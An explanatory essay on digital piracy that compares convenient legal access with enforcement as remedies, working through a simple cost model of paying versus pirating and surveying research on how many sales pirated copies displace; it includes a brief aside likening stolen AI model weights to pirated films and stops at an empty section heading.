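# Convenient legal access versus enforcement as remedies for digital piracy

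## What digital piracy is and the two ways of fighting it

Digital piracy is the copying or consumption of copyrighted digital works, such as songs, films, television series and games, without the rightsholder's permission. It differs from counterfeiting, which is the consumption of unlicensed trademarked products, as defined in *Piracy Landscape Study* (Danaher, Smith and Telang, 2020), a research review for the US Patent and Trademark Office. "Piracy" is a loaded word, and *21 for 2021* (Poort, 2022) suggests "unauthorised online exchange of copyright protected material" as a more neutral description, though most researchers, including Poort, keep the shorter term.

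Rightsholders and governments have two broad remedies. They can improve legal access, meaning any authorised way to get a work, whether through purchase, rental, subscription or a free service with advertising. Or they can use enforcement, which makes piracy riskier or harder. Some enforcement targets users, through lawsuits or through graduated response, a scheme that sends escalating warnings to internet subscribers whose connections are used for piracy, with a penalty at the end. Other enforcement targets suppliers. Authorities shut sites down, rightsholders send takedown notices asking a host or search engine to remove a file or link, and courts order site blocking. Blocking requires internet providers to stop their customers from reaching named pirate sites, but the files stay online.

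A popular account of the past quarter century is that streaming beat piracy after lawsuits had failed to. This is plausible but hard to test, partly because rightsholders pursued both remedies over the same years.

Danaher and colleagues note that a record label may spend millions of dollars establishing a new artist, and that Hollywood budgets regularly run to several hundred million. Every digital copy after the first costs almost nothing to make. In a competitive market, rival sellers push the price of a product down towards the cost of making one more unit, so the price of a digital file would fall close to zero and nobody would recover the money spent on the original. Copyright addresses this by giving the creator the exclusive right to sell copies, and so the ability to charge for them. A pirate has no original investment to recover and can offer the same file for free.

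The cost of copying used to limit the damage from piracy. American publishers pirated European books widely in the nineteenth century, but they had to print and ship each copy. In the 1960s, 70s and 80s, cassettes and video recorders let people copy at home, but each copy required a blank tape. The internet removed the need to print, ship or buy a tape for each copy.

A pirated file is not quite the same product as a legal one. Danaher and colleagues list the possible differences: picture quality, range of titles, release date, convenience, legal risk, the risk of malicious software, and restrictions on what the user may do with the file. Better legal access improves the legal product in some of these respects, and enforcement makes the pirated one worse in others.

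### Pirate and legal channels since 1999

Napster, which appeared in June 1999, let its users search one another's music collections through a central index and then copy songs directly from each other's computers. MP3 compression had already made song files small enough to send over the internet connections of the day. The central index made Napster easy to use but also easy to shut down, and it closed in July 2001 after a court ruling. Its successors spread the work across their users' computers. In 2001 the programmer Bram Cohen released BitTorrent, which breaks a file into segments that a "swarm" of users exchange with one another. Within a few years people were using it to share films and whole television series. Its weakness for pirates is that each participant reveals an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, and rightsholders can collect these addresses.

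File-hosting sites, or cyberlockers, such as RapidShare and Megaupload kept the files on their own servers, so a download passed only between the site and the user, and outsiders could not easily see who was taking what. Pirate streaming sites then let people watch without downloading a file first. Danaher and colleagues cite estimates by the network company Sandvine that BitTorrent's share of North American internet traffic fell from 23% in 2011 to 5% in 2016. Sandvine also estimated that by 2017, 8.8% of North American households had a device running Kodi, a media player for televisions, and that roughly 68% of those devices had add-ons for unlicensed material, which made them similar to a cable box.

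Much piracy is run for profit. A 2014 study for the Digital Citizens Alliance, an advocacy group, estimated that the 600 largest pirate sites earned $227 million a year from advertising, with profit margins of 80 to 94%. Megaupload took more than $110 million in subscriptions through PayPal before US authorities closed it in 2012. Some people therefore pay for piracy, which suggests that pirates don't only want things for free.

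*2025 Piracy Trends and Insights*, a report by the tracking company MUSO, counted 185.6 billion visits to pirate sites in 2025, down from 216.3 billion in 2024. According to MUSO, television accounted for 44.6% of the 2024 visits and music for 6.4%, and streaming had become as common as downloading. Music's small share fits the popular account that convenient legal access reduces piracy, but television's large share fits it less well, since television has had legal streaming for almost as long. One visit may mean a single episode or an entire catalogue, so visit counts are a poor guide to how much people consume or how one medium compares with another.

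Convenient legal access began in earnest on 28 April 2003, when Apple (2003) opened the iTunes Music Store with 200,000 songs at 99 cents each and no subscription. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, presented the store as an answer to piracy, saying, "Consumers don't want to be treated like criminals." The songs still came with digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that limit how a buyer can copy or use a file, and could be played on up to three Macintosh computers. At first, customers needed a Mac and a credit card with a US billing address, so most of the world's music listeners could not use the store.

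Valve, an American games company, launched its online store Steam in the same year. Netflix, which until then had posted DVDs to its customers, added streaming in 2007. Hulu followed in 2008 with American television series, free to watch with a few short advertisements. Spotify opened on 7 October 2008 in Sweden and a few other European countries, according to Quartz's *Europe's most successful tech startup launched 10 years ago* (2018). It offered a free version with advertising and a paid one without. By the end of 2017 it had 71 million paying subscribers and more than 35 million tracks, about 175 times as many tracks as iTunes had when it opened.

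The popular account rests mostly on figures from Spotify's *Form F-1* (2018), the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Worldwide revenue from recorded music fell from $23.8 billion in 1999 to $14.3 billion in 2014, then grew by more than 3% in 2015 and by 6% in 2016. Spotify, writing for investors, credits streaming for the recovery. The timing gives this claim only weak support, because revenue fell by a further $2.6 billion during Spotify's first six years of operation.

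### A service problem, or no competing with free

The best-known statement of the case for legal access comes from Gabe Newell, Valve's co-founder, who told the university newspaper *The Cambridge Student* that "piracy is almost always a service problem and not a pricing problem." MCV's *Illicit file sharing 'a service problem and not a pricing problem'* and GameWatcher (2011) both reported the remark. Newell gave the example of a pirate who offers a game anywhere in the world at any hour, while the legal seller locks it to certain regions, releases it three months after the United States and sells it only in physical shops. ABC News' *DICE* reported that he had already told an industry summit in February 2009 that pirates were "way ahead of us" on service.

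In a 2009 television interview transcribed in GamesRadar+'s *A 16-year-old, 180p clip of Valve's Gabe Newell nailing the piracy issue* (2026), Newell argued that pirates who own $2,000 computers and pay $50 a month for an internet connection are clearly willing to spend money. His other evidence was Russia, which others in the industry had dismissed as a nation of pirates. He said Valve's piracy problem there disappeared once it released its games in Russian and on the same day as elsewhere. By 2011 Russia was Valve's largest market in continental Europe after Germany, according to the transcript of a Seattle conference talk that GeekWire published.

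This is decent anecdotal evidence from someone with unusually good sales data and an obvious interest in the conclusion. But the Russian figure he cited is for sales, which can rise while piracy stays the same. The point about expensive computers applies mainly to people who have them. As Poort observes, some piracy meets demand from people who would not or could not pay the legal price, particularly in poorer countries.

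"Service" also covers release dates, language, ease of use, freedom from DRM, and catalogue fit (the share of what a person wants to watch, hear or play that a legal service offers). A finding about one of these may not apply to the others. The claim also has a modest version, that better service draws some people away from piracy, and an ambitious version, that it makes enforcement unnecessary. People who quote Newell usually have the ambitious version in mind.

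Film executives tended to take the opposite view. "We can't compete with free," said James Gianopulos, co-chairman of Twentieth Century Fox's film business, in 2003. By this reasoning, a consumer who can get and keep a free copy has no reason to buy one, and films should lose the most sales because many people watch them only once.

Smith and Telang (2009), in *Competing with Free*, quote Gianopulos and disagree with him. They argue that free copies are an extreme case of price competition, which sellers survive by offering a different product or serving different customers. They studied films shown on American television over eight months in 2005 and 2006. A broadcast on a free over-the-air network raised a film's DVD sales on Amazon by an average of 118% in the following week. Across their sample, the gain was statistically no smaller for films that were available on BitTorrent at the time.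 This is good evidence against the blanket claim that nobody can compete with free. It is weaker evidence about new releases, since these films had already reached television, and weaker still about the present, since pirated films in 2005 often had poor picture quality and were awkward to play on a television set.

### Less piracy, more legal use, more revenue

People often argue about whether a remedy "works" without distinguishing between reducing piracy, increasing legal consumption and increasing revenue, even though a measure can achieve one of these without the others.

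The displacement rate is the number of legal purchases or views lost for each pirated copy consumed. If the rate is 0.2, preventing 100 pirated downloads brings back about 20 sales. The other 80 downloads came from people who would have gone without. The rate can be negative where piracy works as a free sample and leads people to buy things they would otherwise never have heard of. Likewise, a new legal service can add to what people watch without replacing any of their piracy.

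Legal consumption can also rise without raising revenue, as Newell's own experiments show. Valve quietly varied the price of one of its games and found that gross revenue stayed constant, which means that halving the price doubled the number of copies sold. Price clearly mattered to those buyers, whatever it meant to pirates. Counting only one channel can be misleading too. Revenue from music streaming rose by 60% in 2016, according to Spotify's prospectus, while physical sales fell by 8% and paid downloads by 21%. Some of the growth in streaming probably came from people who would otherwise have bought the same music in another form, and the industry as a whole grew by 6%.

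### How researchers isolate the effect of a measure

Simple comparisons are nearly useless for measuring how piracy affects sales. People who are keen on music or films tend to both pirate and buy a lot, and popular titles are both heavily pirated and heavily bought. Neither pattern shows what sales would have been without piracy. Comparing sales before and after an event is no better, because tastes, incomes and technology also change in the meantime.

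Researchers therefore look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes conditions for some titles, people or countries but not others. They usually analyse it with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in the affected group with the change in an unaffected one. Suppose a streaming service signs a deal with Studio A but not Studio B, and weekly pirated downloads change as follows.

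| | Before the deal | After the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studio A (joins the service) | 1,000 | 700 | −300 |
| Studio B (stays off it) | 800 | 700 | −100 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the deal's effect is −300 − (−100) = −200 downloads. It uses Studio B's fall of 100 to estimate how much Studio A's downloads would have fallen without the deal, perhaps because the weather improved. Looking only at Studio A would attribute its entire fall of 300 to the deal, while comparing the studios only afterwards, when both had 700 downloads, would suggest that the deal had no effect.

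The estimate is accurate only if that substitution is fair. If Studio A's biggest series ended in the same month, the estimate overstates the deal's effect. If the deal led people to stop downloading Studio B's films as well, the estimate understates it. Good studies check whether the two groups moved in parallel before the deal, which helps but can't rule out a coincidence at the time of the deal.

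A randomized experiment avoids this problem. Researchers might give a free subscription to a randomly chosen half of 2,000 households and compare how much each half pirates. With groups this large, the halves are unlikely to differ much in anything except the subscription. Companies can give away subscriptions at random, but legislatures don't apply copyright laws to a random half of their citizens, so most of the evidence on enforcement comes from natural experiments.

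### Why stolen AI models invite the comparison

A trained AI model has much the same cost structure as a film. The weights of a leading model, the learned numbers that make it up, are very expensive to produce but cheap to copy. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model, and the developer cannot call a stolen copy back. Customers can get legal access by paying for an API, which lets them send requests to a model on the provider's computers, or by using an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for download. By Newell's reasoning, cheap APIs and good open-weight models should leave little demand for stolen weights. That follows if people want the illicit copy because the legal one is expensive or inconvenient (price-driven demand), but not if they want powers that only possession gives, such as running the model where its developer can neither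 monitor nor refuse them (control-driven demand). An API cannot offer that control at any price, and open-weight access offers it only for the models that developers have chosen to publish.

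## An economic model of choosing between paying and pirating

Newell's view that piracy is a service problem and Gianopulos's view that nobody can compete with free are both claims about what a viewer considers when deciding where to watch. In *The Effect of Subscription Video-on-Demand on Piracy*, Godinho de Matos, Ferreira and Smith (2017) modeled that decision and then tested the model in a randomized experiment. The model is simple enough to work through by hand.

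A viewer has time to watch L titles a month and can get them in three ways:

- Pay-per-title services such as iTunes charge a price p for each title. Their catalogues are so large that the viewer gets exactly the title they wanted.
- A subscription such as Netflix costs a fee A for the whole catalogue. The viewer also bears a misfit cost m per title, because the catalogue often lacks what they most want and they settle for something else. This is disappointment expressed in dollars, and nobody collects it.
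- Piracy has a one-off learning cost F, such as the effort of working out how to use BitTorrent. After that each title costs c, which covers legal risk, poor picture quality and a bad conscience. Pirates can find almost anything, so there is no misfit cost.

In the model, the viewer fills all the available time whichever channel they use, so the benefit of watching is the same and only the costs matter. Those costs are pL for pay-per-title, A + mL for a subscription and F + cL for piracy. Godinho de Matos and his co-authors solve only the case where A and F are both zero, because their experiment gave a free subscription to people who already knew how to pirate. In that case, the viewer uses whichever channel has the lowest cost per title, and mixes channels only if two tie for the lowest.

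Someone who has already learned to pirate is better off subscribing if A + mL is less than cL, or equivalently if A < (c − m)L. The highest fee this viewer would pay is therefore (c − m)L. In these terms, Newell thinks m is large, if m is stretched to cover region locks and late releases as well as missing titles, and Gianopulos thinks c is close to zero.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. A viewer watches 20 titles a month, a subscription costs $10, m is $0.50 and c is $0.80. The viewer has already incurred F. Renting every title at $3 would cost $60, so the viewer chooses between subscribing and pirating.

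| | Subscription | Piracy | Viewer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10 + 20 × $0.50 = $20 | 20 × $0.80 = $16 | Piracy |
| Fuller catalogue (m = $0.20) | $14 | $16 | Subscription |
| Halved fee (A = $5) | $15 | $16 | Subscription |
| Enforcement (c = $1.05) | $20 | $21 | Subscription |
| Fuller catalogue, split over three $10 services | $30 + $4 = $34 | $16 | Piracy |

At the starting point, the highest fee this viewer would pay is ($0.80 − $0.50) × 20 = $6. Someone who watched 34 titles a month would subscribe even at $10, because the fee is spread over more viewing. A flat fee should therefore attract heavy viewers first, provided they don't run out of things to watch, and do worst with people who want only one series.

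The last row of the table shows the common complaint that streaming is fragmented. All the titles are legally available, but getting them all now means paying three fees. The viewer could subscribe to just one of the three services, but if that returns m to $0.50, the total is $20 again and the viewer is still better off pirating.

In *Piracy and Competition*, Belleflamme and Picard (2004) suggest why separate sellers may let this happen. In their model, copying requires a fixed outlay, much like F, and anyone who finds it worthwhile to copy one work is better off copying both. A low price from one seller discourages people from making that outlay, which also protects the other seller. Each seller therefore has a reason to leave the discounting to its rival. Belleflamme and Picard find that two competing sellers charge more on average than a single owner of both works would, whereas competition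 normally lowers prices. The model covers two unrelated works sold outright, so applying the result to streaming services is an extrapolation, but the incentive looks similar.

The learning cost also makes piracy easier to prevent than to reverse. Suppose our viewer had never pirated and F were $10. Piracy would cost $10 + $32 = $42 over two months, against $40 for the subscription, and $58 over three months, against $60. A viewer who thinks only two months ahead would choose the subscription. Once they have learned to pirate, though, the $10 is already spent, and the subscription has to cost less than $16 a month from then on to be the cheaper option.

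### When piracy costs almost nothing

If c is zero, no fee satisfies A < (c − m)L, and piracy beats even a free subscription unless the subscription's catalogue is perfect. So anyone who knows how to pirate and still pays must see some drawback to piracy. A pirate who turns down a legal offer may have a very low c or may simply dislike the catalogue, so researchers have to measure catalogue fit to tell which.

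Under the same formula, legal access and enforcement can reinforce each other. Suppose a better catalogue lowers m only to $0.40. The subscription then costs $18, and the viewer keeps pirating at $16. If enforcement instead raises c only to $0.95, piracy costs $19, still less than the subscription at $20. With both measures, the subscription costs $18 and piracy costs $19, so the viewer pays.

This doesn't always happen, because where one measure is enough by itself, adding the other changes nothing for that viewer. How the two combine across a whole population depends on how many people are close to switching, which is an empirical question. The theory is firmer when c is near zero for most pirates, since better legal services can then achieve little until something raises c. Godinho de Matos and his co-authors conclude roughly this, arguing that sellers will probably need to make piracy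 riskier or less convenient first. Their research centre receives unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which has an interest in that conclusion.

### A price that ends piracy may not pay

A seller can eliminate piracy by cutting its fee as long as c is above m for everyone, but this may not be its best choice. *Digital Piracy*, a survey of the theory by Belleflamme and Peitz (2010), describes three possible responses. The seller can ignore piracy if copies are too poor or too costly to be a threat, deter it by setting a price low enough that nobody copies, or accommodate it by charging more and letting some people copy.

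To see the trade-off, take 100 viewers like the one above, except that 70 of them are more nervous about piracy and have a c of $1.00. Those 70 will pay up to $10 and the other 30 up to $6. (Assume that viewers who are indifferent pay.)

- At $10, the service earns $700 and 30 people pirate.
- At $6, nobody pirates and the service earns $600.

The seller makes more money by tolerating some piracy, but a fuller catalogue can change this. If m falls to $0.20, the two groups will pay up to $16 and $12. Charging everyone $12 then brings in $1,200, while charging only the nervous group $16 brings in $1,120. The price that ends piracy is therefore the more profitable one, before the cost of licensing the extra titles. Enforcement that raised everyone's c by $0.30 would have the same effect on revenue.

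A seller can also avoid the trade-off by charging different people different prices. Belleflamme and Peitz describe a model by Alvisi, Argentesi and Carbonara in which the best response to piracy may be to add a cheaper, lower-quality version for the people who find copying easiest. In the example with the original catalogue, adding a $6 version for the 30 would bring total revenue to $880 if none of the 70 switched to it. Ad-supported streaming tiers fit this description fairly well.

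Actual prices may be far above the level that would end piracy. Godinho de Matos and his co-authors estimated that the pirating households in their sample would pay at most $3.25 a month for a catalogue the size of Netflix's in the United States, where Netflix then charged $7.99 to $8.99. The sample covered only households in one country that had used BitTorrent, so the estimate isn't a guide to what the public would pay. But a service that cut its price to $3.25 for everyone to win over these households would lose more than half its revenue from each existing subscriber. *Managing Digital Piracy*, another theoretical paper, finds that more piracy lowers legal prices and profits but may leave society better off, because lower prices bring in more legal users.

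### Bundling

A subscription bundles many titles at one price, and the customer can't buy them singly. Bundling suits products that cost almost nothing to copy, since the seller can give each customer more titles at almost no extra cost. It also lets a seller earn more from people with different tastes. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three viewers value two series as follows.

| | Drama | Comedy | Both |
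|---|---|---|---|
| Viewer 1 | $9 | $1 | $10 |
| Viewer 2 | $1 | $9 | $10 |
| Viewer 3 | $5 | $5 | $10 |

Without piracy, the seller earns the most from selling the series separately by charging $5 each, which produces four sales and $20. A bundle at $10 attracts all three viewers and earns $30, because they value each series differently but place the same value on the pair.

Now suppose anyone can pirate either series, at equal quality, for $5 worth of trouble and risk. Viewer 1 gets no net benefit from the $10 bundle but gains $4 by pirating the drama and skipping the comedy. Viewer 2 gains the same amount by pirating only the comedy. To keep both viewers, the seller has to cut the bundle price to $6, which reduces revenue to $18. Selling the series separately at $5 each still earns $20. Piracy has cut bundle revenue by $12 without reducing revenue from separate sales, so the seller should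 now unbundle.

Jin, Wu and Lahiri (2019), in *Piracy and Bundling of Information Goods*, find in a general model that bundling encourages piracy, and that sellers should consider avoiding it when pirated copies are close substitutes for legal ones. Mann (2022), in *Study*, quotes Lahiri on *Game of Thrones*, which viewers could watch only by paying for a whole HBO package. The researchers also found that selling titles individually alongside the bundle is not necessarily a remedy, and that their findings hold even if some consumers refuse to pirate on principle.

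*Trading Higher Software Piracy for Higher Profits* is more favourable to bundling. In its model, a bundle can raise total profit even if it increases piracy of one of the bundled products, and sometimes a seller does best by not bundling even though a bundle would reduce piracy. The two papers seem to differ mainly in what they assume pirates take. In the software model, the bundled products share a single level of piracy, as they might if people copied a whole office suite. In Jin, Wu and Lahiri's model, the pirate takes only one item from the bundle, which is closer to how people pirate television.

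A bigger bundle therefore lowers m at little extra cost for someone with broad tastes, but for someone who wants only one series, it mostly raises the price of that series.

### Search costs and copy protection

The cost c includes the time it takes to find a working copy. Geng and Lee (2013), in *Competing with Piracy*, model this search, with some consumers who must make an effort to search and others who can compare every offer effortlessly. In their model, making pirated copies harder to find or worse in quality reduces piracy effectively. Reducing the number of pirate services works less well, and in an earlier version, *Multi-Channel Sequential Search with Application to Piracy* (2009), it has no effect on the decision to pirate. This makes sense if pirate services are much alike, since a pirate needs only one that works. By this logic, closing a site helps to the extent that it makes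 the remaining ones harder to find or worse to use.

Geng and Lee also find that piracy can raise legal prices. When competition between legal retailers is moderate, some respond to piracy by giving up on the customers who compare every offer and charging the rest more.

Copy protection is meant to raise c. But once a single pirate has removed the DRM, everyone who downloads that copy gets a file without it, and only paying customers face the restrictions, which make the legal copy harder to use. Belleflamme and Peitz point out that the pirated version can then be the better product, as when songs bought from iTunes would not play on other companies' devices.

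Sinha, Machado and Sellman (2010), in *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right*, looked for this effect in surveys of 816 undergraduates in 2007 and 1,312 in 2008 at one large public university. The students treated DRM as a feature of the product and would pay less for music that carried it. The researchers concluded that dropping DRM could turn some committed pirates into customers, and that lower prices could also help sellers. Survey answers are weak evidence of what students would actually pay, and what happened when music sellers dropped DRM is a better test. *Music Downloads and the Flip Side of Digital Rights Management* uses a theoretical model to reach a similar result. In the model, piracy may fall when a seller offers files without DRM, but less piracy doesn't guarantee more profit.

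### What these models leave out

The basic cost model assumes that viewers know what they want, so it does not account for piracy as a free sample. Belleflamme and Peitz review several models in which sampling raises the seller's profit, particularly for niche works.

Pirates can also make a product more valuable to those who pay. Belleflamme and Peitz illustrate this with Takeyama's model of software that becomes more useful as more people use it. The seller would normally have to set a low price to build a large user base. With piracy, casual users enlarge the user base by copying the program for free, while the seller charges keen users a high price. This works only if the original is sufficiently better than the copy. Danaher, Smith and Telang (2013), in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, warn that such theories are open to serious question until someone confirms them with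 market data.

The model also leaves out habit. Few people compare their options every month, so a viewer may keep paying for a subscription, or keep using a pirate site, long after another option has become better. Habit can also help the seller over time, if people who start by copying an artist's music come to like it enough to buy it.

The model includes conscience as part of c, but only as a fixed amount. Belleflamme and Peitz cite Balestrino's argument that piracy carries no stigma because people see no social cost in it, so no norm against it develops. If c depends on what other people do, a measure that slightly reduces piracy could strengthen the norm and reduce piracy further, while a spread of piracy could weaken the norm. Such models also cannot easily explain why people upload files for strangers, since uploading adds to their legal risk and brings them no direct benefit.

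Finally, the model holds L fixed, so a viewer who stops pirating 20 titles watches 20 titles legally instead. This assumes a displacement rate of 1, so the model cannot be used to estimate the real rate.

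## How many sales piracy replaces

Most studies have found that each pirated copy replaces less than the one sale that the cost model assumes. For music and films, estimates usually fall between zero and one sale per copy. A few estimates are negative, meaning that piracy increased legal consumption, and some for books and games are above one.

The main difficulty in measuring how many sales piracy replaces is that keen consumers both pirate more and consume more legally. Poort, Quintais and colleagues surveyed nearly 35,000 people in 13 countries for the Google-funded *Global Online Piracy Study* (2018). At least 95% of the pirates also used legal sources, and the median pirate typically consumed twice as much legally as the median legal user who didn't pirate. Even after the researchers allowed for people's interest in each medium, their time online and the devices they owned, each extra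 pirated book was associated with 0.97 more legal ones. For music the figure was 0.42. A more likely explanation than piracy greatly increasing sales is that a survey question about interest in books captures only part of how much someone likes reading.

Comparisons of sales over time tend to mislead in the opposite direction, because they include the effects of every other change along with those of piracy. Sales of recorded music fell by more than half in the ten years after Napster, and home video sales fell by 27% in the four years after BitTorrent became available.

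### Surveys of individuals

One solution is to find people who pirate more for a reason unrelated to their tastes. In 2003 the economists Rob and Waldfogel surveyed American college students, some at universities with broadband and others at universities with only dial-up. Fast connections made piracy easier, and students presumably did not choose a university for its free music. In a 2006 paper, they estimated that each downloaded album displaced 0.2 purchases, though the true figure could be much higher. Waldfogel surveyed students in 2009 and 2010, when they could buy single songs on iTunes, and found that each pirated song displaced between a sixth and a third of a purchase.

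Rob and Waldfogel (2007) gave students a list of 150 films from the previous three years and asked which ones they had seen and how. *Estimating displacement rates of copyrighted content in the EU* (van der Ende, Poort and colleagues, 2015) explains the method with the example of a student who saw five films legally and five illegally in one year, then none legally and ten illegally in another. The five extra pirated films seem to have replaced five legal ones. Comparing each student with themselves removes the effect of stable differences in taste, but not the effect of changes in taste or free time. A student who has more free time one year will watch more films both legally and illegally, which makes the displacement rate look lower than it is.

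Rob and Waldfogel found that the first viewing of a pirated film displaced about one paid viewing. But the students they studied pirated few films, so piracy reduced their paid viewing by only 2.3%. Bai and Waldfogel (2012) applied a similar method to Chinese university students and found a displacement rate of 0.14. But three quarters of those students' film viewing was unpaid. If all of it was piracy, then out of every 100 films they saw, 75 were pirated, displacing about 10 paid viewings, and 25 were paid. Piracy would then have cost sellers roughly 30% of their potential sales, so the proportional loss was probably far larger than in Rob and Waldfogel's study, despite the much lower displacement rate.

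Poort and colleagues used the same design for recent blockbusters in their 13 countries and found that ten first viewings of pirated films displaced between four and five legal first viewings. Their calculation of the total loss is simple enough to follow:

- The average respondent reported 21.0 legal viewings, and 1.4 first and 1.0 second viewings of pirated copies.
- The pirated first viewings displaced 1.4 × 0.46 = 0.64 legal first viewings, but added about 0.06 legal second viewings.
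- The pirated second viewings displaced 1.0 × 0.30 = 0.30 legal second viewings.
- The net loss was therefore about 0.9 viewings out of a potential 21.9, or 4.1%.

The loss ranged from 0.3% in Japan to 10.3% in Thailand. Poort and colleagues regard 4.1% as an upper bound, partly because the displacement rate for first viewings fell from 0.46 to 0.27 when the data was analysed by quarter instead of by year.

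Rob and Waldfogel had predicted that the average rate would fall as piracy spread. When piracy was slow and awkward, only people who wanted a lot of films bothered to learn how. Once it became easy, it also attracted people who would never have paid much. The lower rates in later surveys fit this prediction, although the later samples also differed in age and nationality.

### Instrumental variables

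An instrumental variable, such as university broadband, changes how much people pirate and affects their legal purchases only through piracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people who see nothing wrong with jaywalking pirate ten more songs a year than people who disapprove of it, and buy three fewer. If attitudes to jaywalking have no other connection with buying music, the ten extra pirated songs must account for the three lost sales, so the displacement rate is 0.3 sales per pirated song.

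The most famous study of this kind is by Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf (2007), who matched downloads from a file-sharing network in 2002 with American sales of popular albums. They used German school holidays as an instrument because German teenagers at home would share more files, making songs easier for Americans to download, but the holidays had no obvious direct effect on American album sales. They found that file sharing had no statistically significant effect on sales of the average album in their sample.

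The economist Stan Liebowitz, whose own 2008 study blamed file sharing for the entire fall in record sales from 1998 to 2003, has disputed this result. He objected that German holidays were too loosely connected to American downloading to support the conclusion, and that other researchers could not obtain the download data to check it. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf defended their finding in a published reply. The first objection is serious, because if German holidays barely affected American downloading, the study could easily have missed a real effect on sales. Even if the result is right, it covers only one year, when most people still bought music on CD.

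Poort and colleagues asked people about jaywalking, taking flash photographs in museums and riding public transport without a ticket. They combined the answers into one measure of how relaxed people were about minor rule-breaking and used it as their instrument. The instrument fails if relaxed people spend more or less on entertainment for reasons other than piracy. An earlier survey by van der Ende and colleagues, at the consultancy Ecorys, used a similar approach on nearly 30,000 internet users in six EU countries in 2014. In the table, a positive number means that piracy displaced legal consumption. The 95% confidence interval is the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data, if the method's assumptions hold.

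| | Poort and colleagues: correlation | Poort and colleagues: instrumental variable | 95% confidence interval | Van der Ende and colleagues: instrumental variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | −0.42 | 0.65 | 0.06 to 1.23 | 0.00 |
| Film and television | −0.52 | 0.14 | −0.45 to 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Books | −0.97 | 1.20 | 0.06 to 2.33 | 0.38 |
| Games | −0.57 | 1.96 | −0.05 to 3.98 | −0.24 |

Using the instrument reverses the sign of every correlation in the later survey, which shows how misleading the naive comparison is. But the intervals are very wide. The one for music includes both almost no displacement and more than one lost purchase per pirated copy.

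The music estimates differ partly because van der Ende and colleagues included live concerts, where gains offset losses on CDs. Poort and colleagues left concerts out of their overall rate, though they also found about three extra concert visits for every ten pirated albums. They found that piracy displaced legal consumption among adults in all four media, though the evidence was weaker for film and television. But among 14- to 17-year-olds, each pirated film or episode seemed to add 0.95 legal ones. Teenagers may use piracy to discover things, and many have little money to spend on legal copies anyway.

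The results for games are the strangest. In the 2014 survey, 100 illegal transactions led to 24 additional legal ones. Van der Ende and colleagues suggest that games companies had become good at converting pirates into customers, for instance by selling extra levels and bonuses. In the later survey, 100 pirated games displaced 196 legal ones. Many of those were free games, and Poort and colleagues warn that dedicated players who pirate console games may have little interest in free ones. The two surveys shared several authors and took place about three years apart. The games market is unlikely to have changed this much in that time, so neither number deserves much confidence.

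### The delayed Ecorys report

The European Commission commissioned the Ecorys study, whose final report is dated May 2015. The Commission released it only in 2017, after Julia Reda, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament, requested it. Critics accused the Commission of burying evidence that piracy was harmless.

Van der Ende and colleagues found no robust evidence of displacement for music, books, games or films in general, but they wrote that piracy might still have an effect their analysis could not prove. Using the film-list method, they did find a robust effect for recent top films, where ten pirated first viewings displaced four legal ones and the total loss was about 5% of sales. The Commission was wrong to withhold a publicly funded study for two years, but the findings were less embarrassing to rightsholders than the delay made them seem.

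### Leaks before a film's release

Researchers can also compare films that leak before their cinema release with films that leak afterwards. Ma and colleagues (2014) studied films in wide release between February 2006 and December 2008 and found that an early leak reduced box office revenue by 19.1% compared with piracy that began after release. This figure is a loss per film, so it can't be compared directly with displacement rates, and it applies only to films that leak early. It suggests that a pirated copy does the most damage before a film is legally available.

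In a 2019 working paper, Burtch and colleagues estimated that a poor-quality pirated copy reduced a film's American box office revenue by 31% from then on, and that a good copy reduced it by a further 14%. McKenzie and Walls (2016) found a much smaller effect in Australia, where 100 downloads of a typical film displaced only about three cinema visits. These findings are hard to reconcile, but the Australian study was peer-reviewed, and its result is closer to the 4.3% loss of cinema visits to blockbusters that Poort and colleagues found.

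### What the published studies find overall

Danaher and colleagues counted 33 peer-reviewed studies of whether piracy harms legal sales, and 29 of them found significant harm. Three of the four exceptions mainly concern physical products: Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf's study of albums, a 2006 Canadian survey about CDs, and Smith and Telang's study of DVDs of films that had already aired on television. Danaher and colleagues suggest that digital piracy competes more closely with digital sales than with discs, but this can only partly explain the exceptions, because many of the 29 studies that found harm also looked at CDs. The fourth exception, by Aguiar and Martens, tracked the browsing of European internet users in 2011. It found no displacement of digital music sales and a small positive effect in some countries, but it measured visits to legal music shops rather than purchases.

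The count is good evidence that piracy usually reduces sales, but poor evidence of how much. Liebowitz attributed the whole decline in record sales to file sharing, while Hong (2013) attributed about 20% of the decline during the Napster period to it, yet both count equally towards the 29. The Australian study, which estimated three lost cinema visits per 100 downloads, also counts the same. Journals may also be more willing to publish a significant effect than a null result. Six of the 29 papers had at least one of the three reviewers as an author, though Smith and Telang also wrote one of the exceptions. Poort and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier studies, which found the evidence insufficient to conclude with certainty that piracy harms sales. That seems too cautious, given how many different designs point towards harm.

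Displacement rates also miss some of the damage, because a survey of what people buy and pirate can't measure the loss of films that were never made. Telang and Waldfogel (2018) found that Bollywood's revenues fell sharply after video recorders brought widespread piracy to Indian cities, and that the number and quality of its films then fell too.

### Displacement in the streaming era

Most of these estimates describe a market in which people bought albums, songs and DVDs one at a time. Koh and colleagues (2019) found that licensed downloads had already been weakening the effect of piracy on music sales by about 15% a year. In their 2020 review, Danaher and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed estimate of how piracy affects music streaming subscriptions.

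Poort and colleagues estimated from a survey that 100 pirated music items displaced about 84 legal downloads but only 2 legal streams, and the effect on streams was not statistically significant. For film and television, they estimated that 100 pirated items displaced 65 legal streams. This suggests that piracy was a smaller threat to music streaming than to video streaming, which fits music's small share of visits to pirate sites.

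Streams are hard to convert into lost sales because a subscriber pays the same fee however much they watch. A service loses money only when piracy leads someone to cancel or never sign up. Suppose someone pirates 30 films a month, each of which costs £4 to rent. Counting every film as a lost rental gives a loss of £120. If the person would otherwise have watched all 30 on a £10 monthly subscription, the loss is £10.

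### From pirated copies to lost revenue

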